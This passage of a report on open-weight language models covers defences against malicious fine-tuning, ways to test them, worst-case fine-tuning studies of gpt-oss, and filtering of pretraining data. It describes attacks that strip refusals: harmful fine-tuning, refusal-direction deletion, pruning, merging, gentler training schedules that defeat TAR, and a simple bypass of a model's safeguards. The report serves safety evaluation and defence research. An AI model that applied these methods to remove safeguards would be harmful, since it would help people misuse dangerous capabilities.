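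Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with up to 27 billion parameters on data that was 20% harmful. With the AntiDote defence, 5.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were then harmful, compared with 38.1% for standard safety training, 28.5% for TAR and 8.8% for Booster. Models trained with AntiDote did about as well as the original models on harmless tasks. They also had low rates of harmful answers under most of 52 other attacks, including jailbreak prompts and changes to the weights.

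Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model protected by Booster, on data that was only 10% harmful, and found that 62.3% of its answers were harmful, compared with 8.8% in the other test of Booster. The two groups used different data and training settings, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that AntiDote's 5.9% may also depend on the attack. Neither Zloczower and colleagues nor Kuo and colleagues tested AntiDote, and all the AntiDote results here come from its designers.

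Safety Anchor is for companies that fine-tune models on behalf of customers. Before training on a customer's data, the company records the model's last hidden activation, the one that determines the next token, for a few harmful prompts called anchors. During training, it penalises any change in those activations:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{customer's data}) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|h_\theta(x_i)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|^2$$

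Here $x_i$ is one of the $K$ anchors, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the recorded activation and $h_\theta$ is the current one. If a recorded activation is (2, 1) and training moves it to (2, 3), the squared distance is 4, and with $\lambda = 50$ a single anchor would add 200 to the loss. The penalty applies only at the anchors and does not limit changes elsewhere in the model.

Lu and colleagues chose the last layer because later layers can undo a restriction on earlier ones. After fine-tuning, 55.9% of answers to harmful requests were harmful when the penalty was applied at layer 30 of 32, but only 5.8% were when it was applied at the last layer. Averaged over four tasks, the rate was 5.7%, compared with 70.7% without a defence and 62.5% with Vaccine, and performance on the customers' tasks did not decline. Even one anchor was enough, apparently because the model represents very different harmful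 requests similarly at the last layer.

These are strong results, but Lu and colleagues ran the tests themselves, and harmful examples made up at most 30% of the data in the main tests. The penalty acts where the model chooses the first token of its answer, so it might not stop training that keeps an opening refusal and changes what follows, an obvious attack for outsiders to try.

Safety Anchor can't protect released weights, because the penalty exists only in the company's training program and an attacker with a copy of the model would leave it out. Its success is evidence only about fine-tuning that the company hosts and controls, not about whether an open model can resist tampering.

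### Is delay worth having?

A defence could still be worthwhile if it made attacks slower or more expensive. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. They accept that some defences may make attacks more expensive on average, and they credit RepNoise and TAR as early progress.

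How much this helps depends on how much computation the attack needs to begin with. Qi and colleagues estimate that the gentler attack that defeated TAR took about $9\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about $7\times10^{23}$ operations by the usual rule of thumb of six per weight per token. The attack therefore used around a millionth of the computation needed to train the model. A defence that multiplied the attack's computation by a thousand would be remarkable, but the attack would still need only about a thousandth of the computation used in training.

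The comparison with safes is also incomplete because fifteen minutes of resistance helps a safe's owner only if a guard or the police may arrive in that time, and nobody interrupts an attacker who is training a downloaded model at home. Once one person has removed the safeguard, they can publish the resulting model so that others can download it.

The measured delays are also unimpressive. In most of Zloczower and colleagues' defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, although they summarise their results by saying that defences mostly delay the return of harmful behaviour. Their experiment can't establish the fewest training steps an attack needs, because they scheduled the learning rate for the full 3,375 steps, so it was still rising at the early measurements. An attacker who planned a shorter run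 might have succeeded sooner.

Partial protection is easier to justify when the person fine-tuning the model isn't trying to remove the safeguard. Qi and colleagues point out that a defence that preserves refusals during ordinary fine-tuning would be useful even if a determined attacker could break it. But it would have to be tested on ordinary fine-tuning, because a defence against malicious fine-tuning doesn't automatically prevent the accidental loss of refusals. RepNoise, for example, lost much of its effect after training on 100 harmless examples.

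A defence that delays the loss of safeguards is also more useful to a company that runs the fine-tuning itself. The company can inspect the data, test the model before the customer uses it, and limit the number of training steps, for example to 500 if the defence holds for that long.

In open-weight models, defences that delay attackers also weaken the model for all legitimate users. TAR is an extreme example, since it removed nearly all of the model's ability in school mathematics, but VAA and SEAM also lowered scores before any attack. An attacker can avoid both the delay and the damage by starting from a comparable open model without the defence, if one is available.

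## Testing open-weight models before release

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues, in their review of open-weight models, point out that OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because copies are already on other people's machines. Tests can influence the decision to publish a model's weights only if they are done before release, and they have to cover how the model behaves after someone modifies it.

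### A test procedure

Most of the misleading results described in earlier sections came from weak attacks or missing comparisons, and a tester can avoid many of them with some planning.

The tester first specifies the attacker's access, data, skill and money. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning means little unless it states the attacker's budget. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Measuring resistance to a hobbyist with one GPU would require a separate test.

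Which attacks to test depends on what access an attacker will have. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, delete a refusal direction, prune the network, merge it with another model or store its weights at lower precision. Casper and colleagues note that pruning, merging and lower precision can all weaken safeguards, and that researchers haven't yet used them to attack tamper-resistant models.

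Testers should run each attack on two models, the protected one and an otherwise identical copy without the protection. If the attack fails on both, the problem is probably with the attack. If it succeeds equally on both, the protection adds nothing against that attack. The 72 attacks on defended models in the previous section would have been hard to interpret without the 12 on undefended ones.

Attack settings that break the unprotected copy may fail on the protected model for trivial reasons. For example, TAR's apparent resistance mostly disappeared when attackers made the start of training gentler. The tester therefore has to tune the settings separately for each model, as TamperBench did with 40 runs per fine-tuning attack. If a gradient attack still fails, the tester should check for gradient masking before concluding that the defence works.

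Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on the random seed. If one seed in five leads to a successful attack on a particular model, a tester who runs the attack once has an 80% chance of missing the vulnerability. With five runs, that chance falls to $0.8^5$, or 33%, and it takes 14 runs to get it below 5%.

Finally, the tester measures harm and capability at several points during the attack and reports both the worst run and the average. In this invented example, the tester measures harm by mean StrongREJECT score and runs each attack with five seeds.

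| Training steps | Unprotected, worst run | Protected, average | Protected, worst run | Exam accuracy in the protected model's worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 59% |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 41% |

At 500 steps, one run against the protected model reached 0.79 and kept nearly all of the model's capability. An attacker would keep that run, so the average of 0.21 understates the risk. The protection worked at 50 steps, so it delays this attack but fails somewhere between 50 and 500. A tester who measured only at 5,000 steps might have concluded that the attack ruins the model, when the attacker could have stopped earlier.

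If no run succeeds, the tester can report only that nothing worked within the stated budget.

### TamperTest and the limits of a single score

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reduce the whole course of an attack to one number. At step $t$ of an attack lasting $T$ steps, they multiply safety by capability, then add up the products over the attack:

$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

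TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. Safety is the share of hazardous-biology questions (WMDP-Bio) that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. Dahlgren and Muhamed measure both over 500 steps, at intervals of 100. Their published scores are all below 1, so they must have divided the integral by $T$, which makes each score an average.

Testing throughout the attack, rather than only at the start and end, gives a higher score to a model that stays safe for 400 steps than to one that fails after 50, even if both finish in the same state. The score is the product of safety and usefulness, so a safe but useless model scores poorly.

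But very different models can get the same score. Here are two invented ones with three checkpoints each.

| Step | Model A: safety × capability | Model B: safety × capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 |
| 250 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 | 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.18 |

The products match at every checkpoint and average 0.33 for both models. After the attack, Model A retains its general ability and answers 70% of the hazardous questions correctly, which is what the attacker wanted. Model B never scores above chance on those questions (with four options, chance accuracy gives a safety score of 0.75), and by the end its accuracy on everything else has also fallen to chance.

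In Dahlgren and Muhamed's tests of eleven models, the LAT version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.321, the circuit breaker version 0.297 and the TAR version 0.145. They compared these with an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.316 but is newer than the model the defences protect, so it isn't a proper unprotected copy. LAT's lead of 0.005 is also too small to be meaningful, since varying the number of examples per training step changed Llama 3.1's score by 0.022.

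TAR's safety averaged 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, had the highest overall score, 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its synthetic training data may have helped. Models that knew little hazardous biology to begin with also score better, whether or not they resist tampering, so the separate curves for safety and capability are more useful than the ranking.

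### What developers report

Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model family from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that released open language models in 2025. Six mentioned curating training data for safety. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. Some of the others may have run tests without publishing them.

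Developers more often report how well the released model refuses harmful requests, but these scores hardly differ between models any more. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), nine open and closed models all score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, where higher scores are safer. Such scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves under attack. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% after a simple bypass.

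Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b by trying to make it as dangerous as they could. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing the model's general abilities. Then they went further than most research on refusals and trained the model to be better at harmful tasks. They trained one version on biology problems with a web browser and another on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software.

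On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, which testing only the released version would not have shown. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold. For biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on every internal biology test but one, where it led by a point. On four tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

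The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity, however, the original model had never refused the test tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because of general faults, such as wasting time on slow commands.

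OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how these results informed the release. The company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

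Judged by the procedure above, the study handled the attacker's budget and effort well. It did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them, which strengthens the conclusion that the added risk was small. The published margins of error come from resampling test results and don't cover differences between training runs. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better data or more elaborate tools could have raised the scores. The finding applies to a 2025 model and doesn't establish that the stronger models developers have released since add equally little risk.

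At least one large open release in 2026 followed the same approach. In July, the American AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, along with tests by four outside organisations. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The model card mentions tests on "refusal-suppressed variants" but doesn't give their scores, so outsiders can't check the conclusion from the card. It also advises developers who build on Inkling to add their own filters instead of relying on its refusals, which is sensible for honest businesses but doesn't stop people who want to misuse the model.

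### Filtering the pretraining data

The main alternative to refusal is to keep hazardous material out of the pretraining data, since fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge that a model never acquired. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

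The filter has two stages. The first checks each training document against a list of keywords that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these keywords pass immediately, as more than 90% did. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples judges whether the remaining documents are hazardous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. In the experiments, both versions of the filter used keywords alone during the main phase of training and discarded 8.4% of documents. The weaker version added the classifier for the final phase.

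The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. That is roughly 1/1,800 of the 550 billion tokens used in training, whereas the attack that defeated TAR took about a millionth of the computation used to train the model it attacked. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not affect the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers.

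The 10,000-step attack still took little computing power, about 17 hours on two GPUs. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that good data may be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. Nobody yet knows how much data an attacker would need.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks. But they were small, had no chat training and performed well below other open models of their size, so filtering could affect a leading model's general performance differently. Casper and colleagues add that the filter removed many harmless documents.

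Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the matching abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together. It is unclear how much this matters, since a person who can find the right paper could also read it. A model that knew the field might be much better at finding and interpreting papers, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

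Filtering training data also cannot replace refusals in general, because some harmful tasks, such as writing a threatening letter, take no rare knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. Filtering may also fall short in specialised biology models. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning and probing can get around it.

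OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, which is a weaker measure than filtering. The model still matched o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction, on biology tests. But half of a large dataset may be plenty to learn from, so this is weak evidence against filtering. Thinking Machines raises the more serious worry that a model with strong general reasoning might work out what the filter removed. The *Deep Ignorance* models were too weak to test that.

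### What the results mean for closed models

A copy of a model's weights lacks the filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a hosted model, and these safeguards matter more as models improve. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, and describes the safeguards it built to release them as a hosted service. OpenAI supported the release of gpt-oss by arguing that even a maliciously fine-tuned version stayed below High, but it can't make that argument for these models.

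A thief who copied a closed model's weights could remove its refusals as easily as anyone who downloads an open model, and would have a more capable model. Keeping the weights secret is therefore part of the safeguard. Developers of closed models can use tampering tests to judge how harmful such a theft would be and how much security the weights need.

Filtered training data would also limit the damage if a model were stolen or a prompt got past the other filters. The method's main weakness is that a model can still use the missing material when given it, and *Deep Ignorance* proposes a use for this. A company could give vetted scientists a database of that material for the model to read when working for them, and withhold it from everyone else.

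### The dispute over open release

Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, a few laboratories would control how AI develops, and nobody else could inspect or change their choices. It also says that researchers learned much of what they know about refusals, including the refusal direction, by studying open-weight models. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and fix flaws. The company proposes to widen access in stages, from a monitored service to hosted fine-tuning and then to published weights, if the evidence at each stage supports it.

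Critics of open-weight release point to the modified models that people share afterward. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the main site for sharing models hosted more than 6,500 with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, complained that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails." Kurtz has a commercial interest, since his company sells protection against attacks that use such models, and a count of models doesn't measure harm. But some harm is well documented. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

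Much of the disagreement is about what baseline to compare a new model against. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both asked how much their model would add to what people could already download. If an equally capable model is available, withholding another prevents little. One company's restraint may also achieve less when others keep releasing models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes China as having embraced open weights.

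Comparing a new model only with existing open ones can hide a growing risk, because the baseline rises with every release. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points above the best open one on a test of dangerous ability, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though together they have raised the best open score by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer who followed that advice would set a fixed limit and withhold any model that exceeded it after tampering, even if a rival had already released something similar. Casper and colleagues want a balance of open and closed models. They think that some models could be too dangerous to open, and that keeping others closed could concentrate too much power. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence should justify moving from one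 stage of access to the next, or what should stop a release.
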